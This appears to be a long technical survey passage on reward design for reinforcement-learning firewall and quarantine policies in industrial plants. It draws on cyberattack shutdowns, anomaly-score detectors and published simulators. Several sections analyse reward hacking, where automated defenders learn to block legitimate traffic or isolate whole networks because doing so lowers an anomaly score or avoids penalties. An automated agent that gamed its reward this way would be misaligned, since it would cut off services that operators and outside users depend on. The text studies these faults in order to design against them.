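The two remaining plants, in China and Indonesia, were due to restart from 9 December, according to The Korea Times' *LG Energy resumes operations at 13 plants after cyberattack* (2026).

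황 explains that a battery plant cannot simply be switched back on because its steps, from making electrodes to assembling, activating and inspecting cells, depend on one another, and because temperature and humidity affect the product's safety. After a cyberattack, staff also have to check the production management system and its data. An attack stopped five plants at the German battery maker Varta on 12 February 2024, and the company did not announce until 14 March that it had restarted much of its production. 황 cautions that recovery times are hard to compare because attacks differ.

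Estimates of LG's daily cost vary widely. *LG Energy Solution shutdown exposes cyber risks of connected factories* (Lee, 2026) reports an estimate from the brokerage Hanwha Investment & Securities that put up to 314.5 billion won ($238 million) of revenue at risk over three days if all 15 plants stayed shut, or about 105 billion won a day. The Associated Press says the affected facilities accounted for nearly a third of the previous year's revenue of 23.6 trillion won. Their share comes to about 21 billion won a day. Lee gives the same daily figure for domestic production alone, so the lower estimate probably covers only the South Korean plants.

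The three-day figure also assumes that no plant restarts early. As a rough illustration, if all the plants were the same size and the last two restarted after 72 hours, the company would have just under 60% of the production loss that figure assumes. Lost revenue also differs from lost profit. Industry experts told The Korea Times that LG could use existing stock and raise production later to make up the lost output. A designer who used the brokerage's figure as c could therefore overstate the cost considerably.

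Colonial Pipeline, which carried about 45% of the fuel used on the US East Coast, had a longer shutdown in 2021. In *Testimony of Joseph Blount* (2021), the company's chief executive told a Senate committee that an employee found a ransom note on the IT network just before 5 a.m. on 7 May. Staff began shutting down the pipeline at about 5:55 a.m. to keep the malware from reaching the OT network, and by 6:10 a.m. they had stopped all 5,500 miles. They began returning all the lines to service on the evening of 12 May, more than five days later.

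For part of that time, the company could not see its OT systems. Employees collected readings by hand along the pipeline and drove more than 29,000 miles to inspect it. *Threats to Critical Infrastructure* (2022), a hearing transcript from the U.S. Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, shows that they also kept the stopped pipeline under pressure so it could restart sooner. They ran small sections manually, but the company decided that repairing critical IT systems would be quicker than running the whole pipeline that way. The chief executive said that many of the people who knew how to operate it manually had retired or were about to.

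Investigators had not confirmed any evidence that the attackers reached the OT network. Asked about this, the chief executive said that even a "one percent chance" of a compromise had made the shutdown worthwhile. Under the c/L rule, acting at 1% makes sense only if the expected damage from an attack is at least 100 times the cost of the shutdown. He was defending a past decision, though, and probably no one had calculated such a threshold that morning.

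Much of the cost fell on people outside the company. Colonial did not own the fuel it carried, and one senator said that nearly 16,000 filling stations had run out. Another asked whether the company's cost-benefit analyses had included the effect of a cyberattack on consumers or the economy, and the chief executive replied, "I would not say that we approached it that way." A policy will block too readily if its reward counts only the operator's own losses, because the reward will also omit the harm to others.

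### Blocks made by mistake

LG and Colonial were responding to real attacks, so their shutdowns show the effects of isolation rather than of a false alarm. A false quarantine could end sooner because there would be no malware to remove. But staff may not know at first that the alarm was false, and if they have to run the same safety checks, much of the disruption will remain. LG's first plants took about 32 hours to restart even though the malware had never become active.

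A web search found no documented case in which a mistaken security block stopped an industrial process. Such cases may still have occurred, as companies have little reason to publicise them. The closest reports describe warnings or smaller disruptions:

- An anonymous reader, commenting on a 2014 post by Ullrich at the SANS Internet Storm Center, described a bad firewall update that cut industrial control hardware off from the machines monitoring it. This was a loss of view, and the comment does not mention any loss of production.
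- Schneider Electric's *Windows Defender update falsely detects some Geo SCADA files* (2023) warned that antivirus software might quarantine files belonging to the company's industrial monitoring program.
- Mechdyne's *rapid response to security incident* describes security software that wrongly cut office computers off from the network after an update. Staff were initially unsure whether they were dealing with a false alarm or the start of an attack through a supplier.

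Siemens warned users of its PCS 7 plant control system that devices could stop working if antivirus software responded to suspected malware by removing an important file. SecurityWeek quotes Siemens as saying that this "can lead to loss of monitoring and control of the plant". Siemens advised plants to group their devices and choose different antivirus settings for each group.

Kaspersky's security product for industrial computers can automatically isolate a machine without operator confirmation when it detects a threat. The company's *About network isolation* (2022) warns that this may switch the device off, cut communication with it or make it inoperable, and may unintentionally affect the control system. Kaspersky says these problems can stem from unusual configurations or from software errors that do not appear in normal use, and that the customer is "fully responsible" for the effect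 on the plant.

This warning concerns individual machines, not the boundary between the networks, but it shows why testing a quarantine only on paper is risky, because some dependencies become visible only when a connection breaks.

Kaspersky's products differ in when they reconnect an isolated computer. Kaspersky's *Computer network isolation* describes a version that reconnects the computer after eight hours by default and lets administrators exempt chosen connections. Another Kaspersky product keeps a manually isolated device cut off until someone reconnects it or 9,999 hours (almost 14 months) have passed. With an eight-hour timer, the invented plant would barely avoid stopping if its tank started empty, but the connection would return four hours too late if the tank started half full. The timer also reconnects the computer even if the threat remains.

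### When a control signal crosses the boundary

The invented plant can run alone because its control loops stay inside it, but some factories are less self-contained. Lim Jong-in of Soongsil University told Lee that IT systems now analyse information from factories and send instructions back to them. Closing the boundary can cut such a factory off from part of its control system.

The effect of a false quarantine depends on what the office sends. Suppose an office program forecasts demand for water and sends a water tank's PLC a new set point every hour. If the firewall blocks these updates overnight, the PLC can keep the tank at the last set point. This may cause no trouble until morning, when the tank is too low because the program could not raise the set point.

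Now suppose the office program calculates the valve position itself. A block breaks the control loop, and the valve stays where it was. Let the tank hold 100 cubic metres and start half full, with 60 cubic metres more flowing in than out each hour. The time until it overflows is

spare capacity ÷ net inflow = 50 ÷ 60 hours, or 50 minutes.

A ten-minute block would raise the water from 50% to 60% of capacity, while a two-day block would flood the site unless a local safety device closed the inlet. If inflow and outflow matched when the block began, the water might stay at a safe level for many hours.

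Stouffer and colleagues warn that a controller may also move to a safe state as soon as it loses the signal. The process would then stop immediately. With the restart cost from the eight-hour example, a ten-minute block would cost more than 400 instead of 0.17, and the first minute would cost the most.

Exempting the pathway from quarantine avoids this harm but leaves an intruder a route for sending false commands. No choice of reward removes this conflict for a pathway that carries control signals. It is safer to move the calculation into the plant, or to program the PLC with a local fallback that can run the process safely while the office is unreachable. Either change makes a quarantine less harmful before any policy has to decide on one.

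### Measuring costs in a simulated ship

Designers can also estimate costs from how the physical system behaves. *AlphaSOC* (Silva, Hickert and colleagues, 2022) did this for the navigation system of a simulated ship with two rudders and thrusters. The sensors, controllers and actuators communicate over the network that the policy defends, so disconnecting a device can push the ship off its intended speed or heading.

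The attacker floods devices with traffic to knock them offline. The defender sees the ship's actual and desired movement, along with alerts that can be false or missing. It can investigate a device, which takes a short time during which the defender can do nothing else. It can also reset the device to a known safe state and change its network address, which takes the device offline briefly.

The reward at each one-second step is a sum over all devices d:

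R = Σ [r × (d is disrupted and the defender resets d) − w_d × (d is disrupted)]

Each condition in brackets counts as 1 if true and 0 if false. The bonus r for a correct reset is 1, and the weight w_d measures how important the device is to controlling the ship. Silva and colleagues calculated these weights from experiments in the simulation instead of asking experts, as Mern and colleagues had done for their industrial network.

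A device counts as disrupted whether the attacker has knocked it offline or the defender is resetting it. This is sensible because the ship drifts off course either way. Suppose a reset takes ten seconds. Resetting a healthy sensor with a weight of 0.1 would incur a penalty of 1, while resetting a healthy rudder controller with a weight of 0.5 would incur a penalty of 5. The policy should therefore require stronger evidence before it resets the rudder controller.

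Silva and colleagues trained the policy with PPO for 1,500 episodes, each lasting 1,000 simulated seconds. The policy performed nearly as well as an ideal defender that learns of every attack immediately. In 100 test episodes, most of its actions were investigations of devices, and it found and dealt with attacks within 25 seconds on average. Investigating often makes sense under this reward because it avoids the penalty for taking a healthy device offline. The paper does not report how often the policy reset healthy devices, so it provides little evidence about false alarms.

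Fixed weights also leave out some of the physics. Losing one rudder may be tolerable when the other still works, but the formula just adds the two penalties. A rudder matters more in a narrow channel than on a straight course in open water, yet its weight stays the same. Because the penalty is the same every second, the formula also cannot represent a sudden jump like the one at eight hours in the invented plant.

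Engineers could adapt the method to a firewall by measuring pathways instead of devices. In a simulation of the plant, they could close one pathway at a time for ten minutes, an hour, eight hours and two days, repeat each test with different starting levels in the storage tank, and record the lost production and restart time. They would also need to close pathways in combination, because a plant may cope without either remote support or office logins but struggle to recover from a fault when both are missing.

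## Anomaly scores and how they become rewards

Measurements like these show the harm from closing each pathway, but a policy also needs evidence about whether an attacker is present. Much of that evidence comes as anomaly scores. A designer can use a score as an input to the policy, as a condition for acting, or as the reward itself. Using it as the reward is risky because blocking traffic can lower the score even when there was no attack.

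### How a detector produces a score

Some detectors count events in network traffic. Rawat, Bairagi and colleagues (2026), in *An Emulation-Anchored Digital Twin Testbed for Cyberattack and Defense Analysis*, built an emulated hospital network that includes office systems, a buffer zone and building controls. Their detector gives each machine points for certain events, up to a cap for each type. These are three of them:

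| Event | Points each | Cap |
|---|---|---|
| Connection from another network zone | 0.08 | 0.35 |
| Incoming remote login connection (SSH) | 0.12 | 0.45 |
| Industrial control traffic (Modbus) from outside the OT network | 0.20 | 0.55 |

The detector adds up the points, caps the total at 1, and combines it with a similar score from the machine's logs. It labels a machine suspicious at 0.55 and compromised at 0.75. Rawat and colleagues set the points and caps by hand so that ordinary traffic would stay below 0.55. Suppose a supplier's engineer opens five SSH connections from another zone, and each connection counts as both of the first two events. The machine would score 0.35 + 0.45 = 0.80, and the detector would label it compromised.

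Other detectors monitor the physical process. They predict each reading and measure how far off the prediction was. For the water tank, let r be the measured level minus the predicted one, and let μ and σ be the average and standard deviation of r in normal operation. One common score is

s = ½ × ((r − μ) ÷ σ)²

If μ is 0 and σ is 2 cm, a reading 6 cm above the prediction scores 4.5. With several sensors, the full formula also accounts for how their errors normally vary together. The detector raises an alarm when s passes a threshold, which engineers might set so that only 1% of normal readings exceed it. If the errors follow a bell curve, that threshold is about 3.3.

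### Why a score is not a probability of attack

When Rawat and colleagues sent only harmless web traffic through their network, the hospital's public web server had a steady score of 0.35. It had received seven connections from another zone, enough to reach the cap. Since there was no attack, the score did not mean a 35% chance of one.

Even a number called a probability may not be one. If a machine's neighbour looks compromised, the same detector calculates the machine's "compromise probability" as 1 − e^(−v), where v is the average severity rating of the machine's own known vulnerabilities. These ratings normally run from 0 to 10. With one compromised neighbour, an average rating of 5 would give a probability above 99%, even if nothing unusual had happened on the machine itself.

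An anomaly score is calibrated if it matches how often attacks occur at that score. For example, 80% of the periods with a score of 0.8 would contain an attack. Checking calibration requires records of many confirmed attacks, mixed with normal operation in realistic proportions, and few plants have such records.

An alarm threshold can also stop working when normal operation changes. Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Detection Fail?*, applied the prediction-error score to the output of five detectors, using recordings from the SWaT water-treatment testbed. They set each threshold so that 1% of the normal training readings would score above it. In the later test recording, 78% to 80% of normal readings scored above the threshold with four of the detectors, and 1.3% did with the fifth. If a firewall closed for ten minutes after each alarm, those four detectors would keep it closed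 almost all the time.

Refitting a detector's model of normal operation to recent data can help, but it can also teach the detector that an attack is normal. Shi and colleagues tested refitting on 15 combinations of detector and dataset, measuring how often a randomly chosen attack reading scored higher than a randomly chosen normal one. Refitting lowered this rate in all eight cases that had failed a preliminary check for whether to refit, and raised it in four of the seven that had passed. A detector refitted during a long quarantine might similarly learn that a silent pathway is normal, then raise an alarm when ordinary traffic returns.

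### One attack window in 10,000

Even a detector with stable error rates produces mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose a detector classifies each 30-second window, flagging 99% of attack windows and 1% of normal ones. If one window in 10,000 contains an attack, 10,000 windows would produce on average 0.99 correct alarms and about 100 false ones, so only about 1% of the alarms would be correct.

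A day has 2,880 such windows, which gives about 29 false alarms. If each one triggers a ten-minute block, the pathway is closed for about 4.8 hours a day. If the firewall ignores alarms that arrive during a block, the total falls to about four hours. The detector would correctly flag an attack window about once every three and a half days.

Stefan Axelsson applied this argument, known as the base-rate fallacy, to intrusion detection in 2000. In *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, Erbacher (2022) found that most detectors that do not rely on known attack signatures still had false-alarm rates of around one in 100, with rare exceptions near one in 1,000. In the example, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,000 for half of the alarms to be real.

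Research datasets can hide the problem because they contain far more attacks than a real network would. Erbacher cites one in which attacks made up 40% of the test data. On that dataset, 98.5% of the example detector's alarms would be real, compared with 1% in the plant. A score calibrated on that data would greatly overestimate the probability of an attack in the plant.

Published false-alarm rates can also be hard to compare because papers define them differently. *SoK* (2023), a review of how researchers evaluate industrial intrusion detectors, defines the false-positive rate as the share of normal behaviour that triggers an alarm. Erbacher found that some papers instead reported the share of alarms that were false. The example detector has a false-alarm rate of 1% by the first definition and 99% by the second.

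### Observation, trigger or reward

When the score is an observation, it informs the policy's decision but does not enter the reward. With the costs from the one-pathway example, this gives

- action = π(all scores so far, whether the pathway is open)
- reward = −2 × (pathway closed) − 100 × (attacker uses the open pathway)

where π is the policy and the conditions in brackets again count as 1 or 0. Suppose a supplier's file upload produces a score of 0.9. Blocking the pathway earns −2, and leaving it open earns 0 because there is no attacker. If the same score came from an attacker using the pathway, leaving it open would earn −100. The policy therefore has a reason to learn which high scores matter.

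Le and Stadler use their packet counts in this way, to update the defender's belief, while the costs depend on the true condition of the hosts and tanks. A simulator can calculate these costs because it tracks the attacker. In a live plant, the operators may not find out until much later, if ever, whether an attacker was there.

When the score is a trigger, it determines which actions the policy may take:

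- if s ≥ τ, the policy may wait or block
- if s < τ, the policy may only wait

With a threshold τ of 0.8, the policy may block at a score of 0.9 but does not have to, so it could still ignore most of the 29 daily false alarms. It cannot block at a score of 0.7, even if other evidence points strongly to an attack.

In Dutta, Al-Shaer and Chatterjee (2021), in *Constraints Satisfiability Driven Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defense*, the policy can move the threshold itself. Their simulated networks have 100 or 200 devices, and each device has a risk score that averages the results of its active detectors. The policy can raise or lower the threshold above which it wipes and reinstalls devices, or change how many detectors are running. The reward is

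R = −(healthy devices reinstalled × C₁) − (all devices reinstalled × C₂) + (attack ended × I) − (attacker reached its goal × C₃)

where C₁, C₂ and C₃ are costs and I is a bonus. As an illustration, let C₁ be 5 and C₂ be 1. If the policy reinstalls ten devices and four were healthy, it loses 20 for the mistakes and 10 for the work. The risk score does not appear in the formula, so the policy gains nothing just by lowering it. This reward is also somewhat more practical outside a simulator, because in this model reinstalling a device reveals whether it was compromised. Closing a firewall pathway gives no such confirmation.

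The policy removed the attacker in about 99% of tests. Dutta and colleagues report its rewards and how quickly attacks ended, but not how many healthy devices it reinstalled. The policy could therefore have achieved this success rate while reinstalling many devices unnecessarily.

The score can also be the reward itself. The simplest version is

reward = −s

If the score falls from 0.9 to 0.1 after a block, the reward rises from −0.9 to −0.1. This reward is convenient because it works on live equipment and doesn't require anyone to know whether an attack took place.

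### How a block can lower the score without stopping an attack

If the detector measures traffic through a pathway, closing the pathway removes the traffic and lowers the score, whether the traffic came from an attacker or a supplier's engineer.

Suppose a policy controlled the firewall in front of the hospital web server and received a reward of −s for every 30-second window. Harmless visitors would keep the score at 0.35, so leaving the server open for a day would earn −1,008. Blocking everyone would earn 0, so the best policy would be to close the website permanently, even if no attack had occurred.

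A penalty for closed time could prevent this. If an attack raises the score to 0.80, a penalty of 0.5 per window would leave it worthwhile to block the attack but not ordinary visitors. But the penalty has to fall between 0.35 and 0.80, and those numbers come from the detector's hand-set caps. If an engineer doubled the first cap to 0.70 and busy periods pushed the score that high, the same penalty would no longer be enough to discourage blocking ordinary visitors, even though closing the website would do as much harm as before.

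The flaw depends on where the detector is. If it counts connection attempts on the office side of the firewall, including those the firewall rejects, the score will stay high during a block while an attacker keeps trying, and will fall mainly when the attempts stop. An attacker could still stop and wait for the block to end, so even then a low score would not show that it was safe to reopen.

Rawat and colleagues also trained a firewall policy on their hospital network. The policy can block or allow an address or a port, or do nothing. It earns +1 if two protected machines have had no failed SSH logins in the last five seconds, and −1 if they appear to be under attack. If it blocks the SSH port, nobody can attempt to log in, so no logins fail and the policy earns +1 at every step. This also locks out legitimate administrators, but the published reward doesn't penalize that.

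Each training episode starts with an attack and finishes when the attack ends or the episode reaches its step limit, so the policy sees little normal operation in which an unnecessary block could cause trouble. Rawat and colleagues show that the policy learned to stop the attacks, but do not measure how much legitimate traffic it blocked. They warn that automatic blocking could interrupt essential hospital services, and want future versions to let staff review or override the policy's actions.

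The reverse reward, which rises with the anomaly score, has a similar weakness. *An Adaptive Multi-Layered Honeynet Architecture for Threat Behavior Analysis via Deep Learning* (2025) proposes such a reward for decoy systems, which are meant to attract attackers and record what they do. The reward is intended to encourage the policy to engage with unfamiliar attackers, but a faulty program could also produce unusual logs and raise the reward.

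### When the detector judges the response

In *CyberForce*, Feng, Huertas Celdrán and colleagues (2023) measured how a detector behaves after a response. They used ten Raspberry Pi computers that served as radio sensors, so their evidence comes from real devices but not from an industrial plant. They infected the devices with six types of malware, and the policy chose among four countermeasures, such as changing a device's network address or disguising its files.

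Their detector is an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress and reconstruct data from normal operation. It monitors 85 kinds of software event and reconstructs unfamiliar patterns poorly, so the reconstruction error serves as the anomaly score. Two minutes after a countermeasure, the detector checks the device again:

- reward = +1 if the score is below the threshold
- reward = −1 if the score is above it

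Before any countermeasure, the detector recognised each type of malware at least 99% of the time. It also correctly recognised more than 99% of cases in which the right countermeasure had returned the device to normal. After the wrong countermeasure, its results were much worse:

| Malware | Wrong countermeasures that the detector correctly judged to have failed |
|---|---|
| Ransomware_PoC | 100% |
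| Bdvl | 48% to 60% |
| Beurk, The Tick, Jakoritar and Dataleak | 0% to 0.3% |

For four of the six types, the policy would therefore receive +1 almost every time, whichever countermeasure it chose. The response apparently made the device look normal without removing the malware. Alternatively, some countermeasures that Feng and colleagues classed as wrong may have worked.

Feng and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the detector gives accurate feedback, and report that the trained policy chose the right countermeasure more than 98% of the time. These results are hard to reconcile, because if a policy gets +1 for any countermeasure, it gets the same reward for a wrong one as for the right one. The measurements still show why designers should test a detector after each possible response, including the wrong ones, before using it to calculate rewards.

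### A detector that monitors the water tank

A process detector should be less vulnerable to this flaw, because closing a firewall does not remove the water from a tank. No known study trains a quarantine policy on both kinds of score, but reasoning through four cases suggests how the scores would differ. The table assumes that the traffic detector monitors only traffic passing through the pathway and that the process detector is inside the plant.

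| Situation when the block begins | Traffic score | Process score |
|---|---|---|
| No attacker, and the plant can run without the pathway | Falls | Stays low |
| No attacker, but the plant needs the pathway | Falls | Rises as the process drifts |
| Attacker is using the pathway but has not touched the process | Falls | Stays low |
| Attacker has already tampered with the tank | Falls | Stays high until the process recovers |

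A reward based on the traffic score favours blocking in all four cases. A reward based on the process score gives no benefit for a harmless false quarantine and penalizes a damaging one, which is much closer to what the plant needs. But it gives no immediate benefit for stopping an attacker early, before the process changes. If the attacker has already reprogrammed a PLC, closing the pathway may be right, but the process score will stay high until someone repairs the PLC.

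The process score is also dangerous as a trigger because a false quarantine can prolong itself. The quarantine may stop set-point updates, so that the tank drifts away from its predicted level and the score rises. If a high score prevents the policy from reopening the pathway, the block stays in place. For a detector in the office, the block may instead cut off the readings the detector needs.

A process reward could even favour shutting down the plant. A stopped pump and a still tank may be easier to predict than a running process, so the anomaly score could fall if the detector has learned what a normal stoppage looks like. The reward would still need a separate penalty for lost production.

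### A simulated ship with false and delayed alerts

The ship-control simulator IPMSRL uses alerts as observations and calculates rewards from the true state of the network. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Maritime Operational Technology Cyber Security* (Wilson, Menzies and colleagues, 2024) introduced it to model the systems that control a ship's propulsion and chilled water. An attacker spreads through operator screens, controllers and network switches towards critical equipment. The defender can contain a machine, remove the infection, return the machine to service, or wait. Containing a machine stops the infection from spreading from it but also takes it out of operation.

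An episode lasts up to 50 steps. The defenders lose if the attacker reaches critical equipment and win if no machine is infected or still contained, so they cannot win by leaving every machine contained. The reward also penalizes containing a machine that is not infected.

In the first experiments, alerts could be missing but not false. Wilson and colleagues scored a win as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. Two learned defenders averaged almost exactly 1 when every alert arrived, 0.98 when 75% arrived and 0.79 when half did. With no alerts, they averaged about 0.5, because nearly every episode ended in a draw.

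Wilson, Holmes and colleagues (2024), in *Applying Action Masking and Curriculum Learning Techniques to Improve Data Efficiency*, then added false alerts and delays. They compared policies trained with PPO against fixed rules written with a security expert. Under these rules, a machine with an alert is contained, then cleaned and restored. They also tested an action mask that forbids containing or cleaning a machine that has no alert.

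| Setting or result | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alert per machine per step | 0% | 1% | 3% |
| Missed alert per infected machine per step | 0% | 10% | 25% |
| Longest alert delay | None | 1 step | 2 steps |
| Chance that a defensive action fails | 0% | 10% | 25% |
| Average reward, fixed rules | 0.988 | 0.883 | −1.895 |
| Average reward, learned policy | 0.977 | 0.104 | −2.791 |
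| Average reward, learned policy with mask | 0.977 | 0.816 | −0.743 |

Even a 3% false-alert rate adds up across a network. An illustrative network of 20 machines would have a 46% chance of at least one false alert at each step, and about 30 false alerts over a full episode.

The fixed rules matched or beat both learned policies in the easy and medium settings, but did much worse than the masked policy in the hard one. Training the policy on the easy and medium settings first, a method called curriculum learning, raised its reward in the hard setting to −0.569 without the mask. Adding the mask raised it to 0.137, the best result in that setting.

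Wilson and colleagues suggest that the fixed rules performed poorly because they could not distinguish false alerts from real ones. This is plausible, but the hard setting also had more missed alerts, longer delays and more failed actions, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of false alerts. The extension reports average rewards but not how many healthy machines the policies contained or for how long, so a higher reward could come from fewer false containments, faster removal of the attacker, or both.

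The mask prevents the policy from containing a machine when there is no alert, but a false alert can still lead to a mistaken containment. The mask also delays the response to a real attack until an alert arrives. The policy can return a contained machine to service before the alert clears, so a persistent false alert need not keep the machine offline. A firewall trigger could work the same way, requiring an anomaly score to block traffic but not to reopen the connection.

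IPMSRL remains a research tool. Wilson and colleagues say it needs further work before it can represent a real system. BMT, the engineering company that developed it, describes its use as "early-stage prototyping" on its page *IPMSRL*. BMT also mentions possible applications in ports, energy and offshore wind, but gives no results from them.

Other recent designs also base rewards on what actually happened. *OpenSec* (2026), a test environment for AI agents that respond to security incidents, scores each containment action against the facts of the simulated attack. It penalizes wrong containment more than inaction and does not penalize missed containment, so it could encourage an agent to do too little. *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks* (2025) uses a general network simulator with five defenders and both false and missed alerts. Its rewards depend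 on whether attackers compromise machines and on whether ordinary users can reach critical services, so blocking legitimate traffic can lower the reward even when it makes the alerts stop.

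## Over-isolation and the reward faults that produce it

Even a reward based on what actually happened can teach a policy to block too much, because the designer still has to choose the size of each reward and penalty. The published rewards discussed here come from general cyber-defence simulators and a small office-type testbed, not from industrial plants. The worked examples use invented numbers except where a source is named.

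### What counts as over-isolation

A policy over-isolates when it isolates the networks more than the policy with the lowest expected total harm would. That total includes attack damage, lost production, disruption from switching the quarantine on or off, and harm to people outside the company, whether or not the training reward counts them.

To measure the gap, take any moment in an incident and let h be everything the defender has observed so far. Then let

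- Q(h, closed) = the lowest expected true cost from now on if the pathway is closed for the next period
- Q(h, open) = the same if the pathway is open for the next period

The policy over-isolates whenever it has the pathway closed even though Q(h, closed) is higher than Q(h, open). The difference between the two values measures how much worse that decision is than having the pathway open. The policy's total over-isolation is the sum of these differences over a run, averaged over many runs.

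If switching is free and the costs match the one-pathway example, closing the pathway costs 2 per period and an attacker on the open pathway costs 100. When the believed probability of an attacker is 0.5%, leaving the pathway open has an expected cost of 0.5, so each closed period adds 1.5 of over-isolation, or 90 over sixty periods.

A policy can also make the opposite mistake and leave the pathway open when closing it would cost less. Over a run of fixed length, the two kinds of mistake account for the whole shortfall:

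policy's expected true cost − lowest possible expected true cost = over-isolation + over-exposure

The ideal defender in the comparison has only the information that the real defender had, because measuring the real defender against one with hindsight would make every unlucky guess look like a fault.

Over-isolation describes a policy, while "hackable" describes a reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the definition Skalse and colleagues proposed in 2022, which calls a reward hackable if optimising it can decrease the true reward. Poor training can make a policy over-isolate even under a sound reward, and a hackable reward may do no harm if the policy never learns to exploit it.

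### A false alarm, justified caution and unfinished training

One false quarantine does not show that a policy over-isolates. *SecODD* (2026), a proposal for defining the conditions under which autonomous cyber defences may act, describes an agent that sees a burst of file renaming on an important server, suspects ransomware and isolates the server. The renaming is part of an approved data migration, and the isolation disrupts a service customers use.

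A false quarantine is over-isolation if isolating every time the agent sees the same evidence would cause a greater total loss than never isolating. Suppose isolating the server causes a loss of 10 and unchecked ransomware causes a loss of 500. If 20 of 100 such bursts are ransomware, the total loss is 1,000 from always isolating and 10,000 from never isolating, so the false quarantine was bad luck. If only one in 100 is ransomware, the loss from never isolating falls to 500, and the same response is over-isolation. *SecODD* recommends requiring two independent signs of ransomware and reducing the agent's authority when it has no information about planned changes.

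Justified caution can also produce many false quarantines, as the c/L rule showed. To test for it, divide the cost of closing by the belief at which the policy blocks. For a pathway to a chemical reactor that costs 100 an hour to close, and a policy that blocks at a belief of 0.05%, this gives

100 ÷ 0.0005 = 200,000

The policy is right if an attacker could do at least 200,000 in damage per hour. An explosion could easily exceed that, but if the worst outcome is a spoiled batch worth 20,000, the policy is over-isolating. Engineers may disagree about the damage, but they can discuss it in terms of a specific number.

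A policy may also block too much because its training stopped early or got stuck. Engineers can check for this by comparing its training reward with that of simple alternatives, such as never blocking. If an alternative that blocks less earns more, training failed to find the best policy for that reward, and the reward itself may be fine.

Published papers often make this hard to judge. *SoK: The Pitfalls of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cybersecurity* (McFadden, Foley and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 66 papers and found that 28 did not show that training had settled on a stable policy, and another 19 showed it only partly. Results can also vary widely between training runs. *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (Rice, Park and Kwasinski, 2026) retrained KEEP, a well-known defender, on CAGE Challenge 4, a widely used simulation of a company network. Three long runs with the same reward but different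 random seeds ended with average scores between −317 and −190.

Poor learning may have caused over-isolation in NetForge RL, a simulator of attacks on networks of up to 100 machines. *Event-Driven Temporal Graph Networks for Asynchronous Multi-Agent Cyber Defense in NetForge_RL* (Jankowski, 2026) compares a new training method with two existing ones under the same reward formula. The existing methods earned 28,347 and 26,649, less than half of the new method's 57,135. Jankowski says the existing methods kept attackers out through "scorched earth" isolation of machines wholesale. If so, they could have earned more by isolating less.

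The evidence for this is thin, though. The paper does not count isolated machines. Jankowski infers the isolation from the absence of successful attacks and the small number of services restored (13 and 5, against 144). But a network without successful attacks has little to restore. Each defender also trained against a different attacker, so the scores are not strictly comparable. The current version of the paper reports no policies trained to convergence and no validation on real networks.

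### When closing a pathway is free

The simplest reward fault is to penalize attacks but not lost availability. The threshold c/L is then zero, and since the belief never falls exactly to zero, the best policy is to block and never unblock.

Over-isolation can be worse than having no defence. In the one-pathway example, an attacker is present about 0.99% of the time in the long run, so leaving the pathway always open produces a loss of about 990 over 1,000 periods. If the true loss from closing it is 2 per period, keeping it always closed produces a loss of 2,000, yet earns a perfect score under the faulty reward. McFadden and colleagues give a similar example of a misaligned reward, in which a policy defends a network by locking every account.

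Phan, Nguyen and Bauschert (2026), in *DeepStage*, published a reward that makes isolation free in one situation. They trained a defender on six virtual machines, with this reward at each step:

α × security score − β × 0.1 × cost of the action

Isolating a machine has a base penalty of 0.80, and the weights α and β depend on the stage of the attack. In normal operation β is 0, so isolation has no penalty. When an attacker is stealing data β is 2, so the penalty is 0.16. The penalty is therefore lowest when there is no attack, which contradicts the paper's general explanation that β falls in the later stages to allow more disruptive responses.

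The zero may have done little harm in this testbed, because the system keeps to ordinary monitoring when it detects no attack. The danger comes from false alarms, because if β follows the true stage, as the security score does, the policy receives no penalty for isolating a healthy machine. Phan and colleagues report that the defender stopped 84.7% of attacks before they reached a critical stage, but they do not report how often it isolated healthy machines.

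A cap on the recurring penalty for isolation can also let a defender isolate more machines without increasing that penalty. *Towards Hierarchical Cyber Defense with Large Language Models* (Doppalapudi, Bastian and Shah, 2026) uses Cyberwheel, a simulator from the US Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Isolating a machine incurs a penalty of 1 immediately and 0.1 per step afterwards, but the total recurring penalty is capped at 1.5 per step, which 15 isolated machines reach. In the largest network, keeping all 1,010 machines isolated would therefore incur the same penalty per step as keeping 15 isolated. Isolating a healthy machine also carries a one-off penalty of 10, which discourages mistaken isolation but gives no reason to end it.

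An episode can also end before the harm from over-isolation appears. The espionage scenario, one of five listed in reforcemind's *NetForge RL* code repository, ends once every infected machine is isolated. A defender could meet this condition by isolating the whole network, and the simulator would stop before the company had to work without its machines.

Many designers avoid this fault. Lee, Godin and colleagues (2026), in *Zero Trust-Enabled Adaptive Incident Response using Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, compared six recent studies and judged that four had rewards that balanced security against continued operation. Their own reward penalizes excessive isolation and service interruptions. The other two studies may still have penalized blocking, since a reward can include some penalties for actions without balancing the two goals properly.

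### When a correct block pays more than a wrong one costs

Some rewards pay the policy for each correct block and penalize each wrong one. Let the payment be g, the penalty w and the belief b, and suppose that leaving the machine or pathway alone earns 0. Blocking has a positive expected reward when

gb − w(1 − b) > 0, or equivalently b > w/(g + w).

NetForge RL pays 5 for isolating a compromised machine and −2 for isolating a healthy one in its ransomware scenario. Ignoring action costs and later effects, the threshold is 2/7, or about 29%. A policy that isolates machines at a belief of 30% is wrong seven times in ten, but still earns an average of

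0.3 × 5 − 0.7 × 2 = 0.1

per isolation.

Other parts of the reward can raise the threshold considerably. Jankowski's paper lists an action cost of 1 for isolation, which raises it to 3/7, or 43%. The reward also includes a closed-time charge, which at each step subtracts 5 times the share of machines that are isolated. In a network of 100 machines, that is 0.05 per step for each isolated machine. If the machine stays isolated for 20 steps, the threshold rises to 57%. After 80 steps, the action cost and the closed-time charge together cancel the whole reward for a correct isolation. The closed-time charge therefore makes the reward much less lopsided than the 5 and the 2 alone would make it.

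The size of the penalty for isolating a healthy machine is a poor guide to how readily a policy will block, because the threshold also depends on the bonus for a correct isolation. Cyberwheel's penalty is 10 and NetForge's is 2, but Cyberwheel's bonuses are also larger. Doppalapudi and colleagues give 15 for blocking an attacker's movement and 25 for protecting a critical asset. If a correct isolation earns one of these bonuses, the threshold is 10/25 (40%) for the first and 10/35 (2/7) for the second, which is the same as NetForge's.

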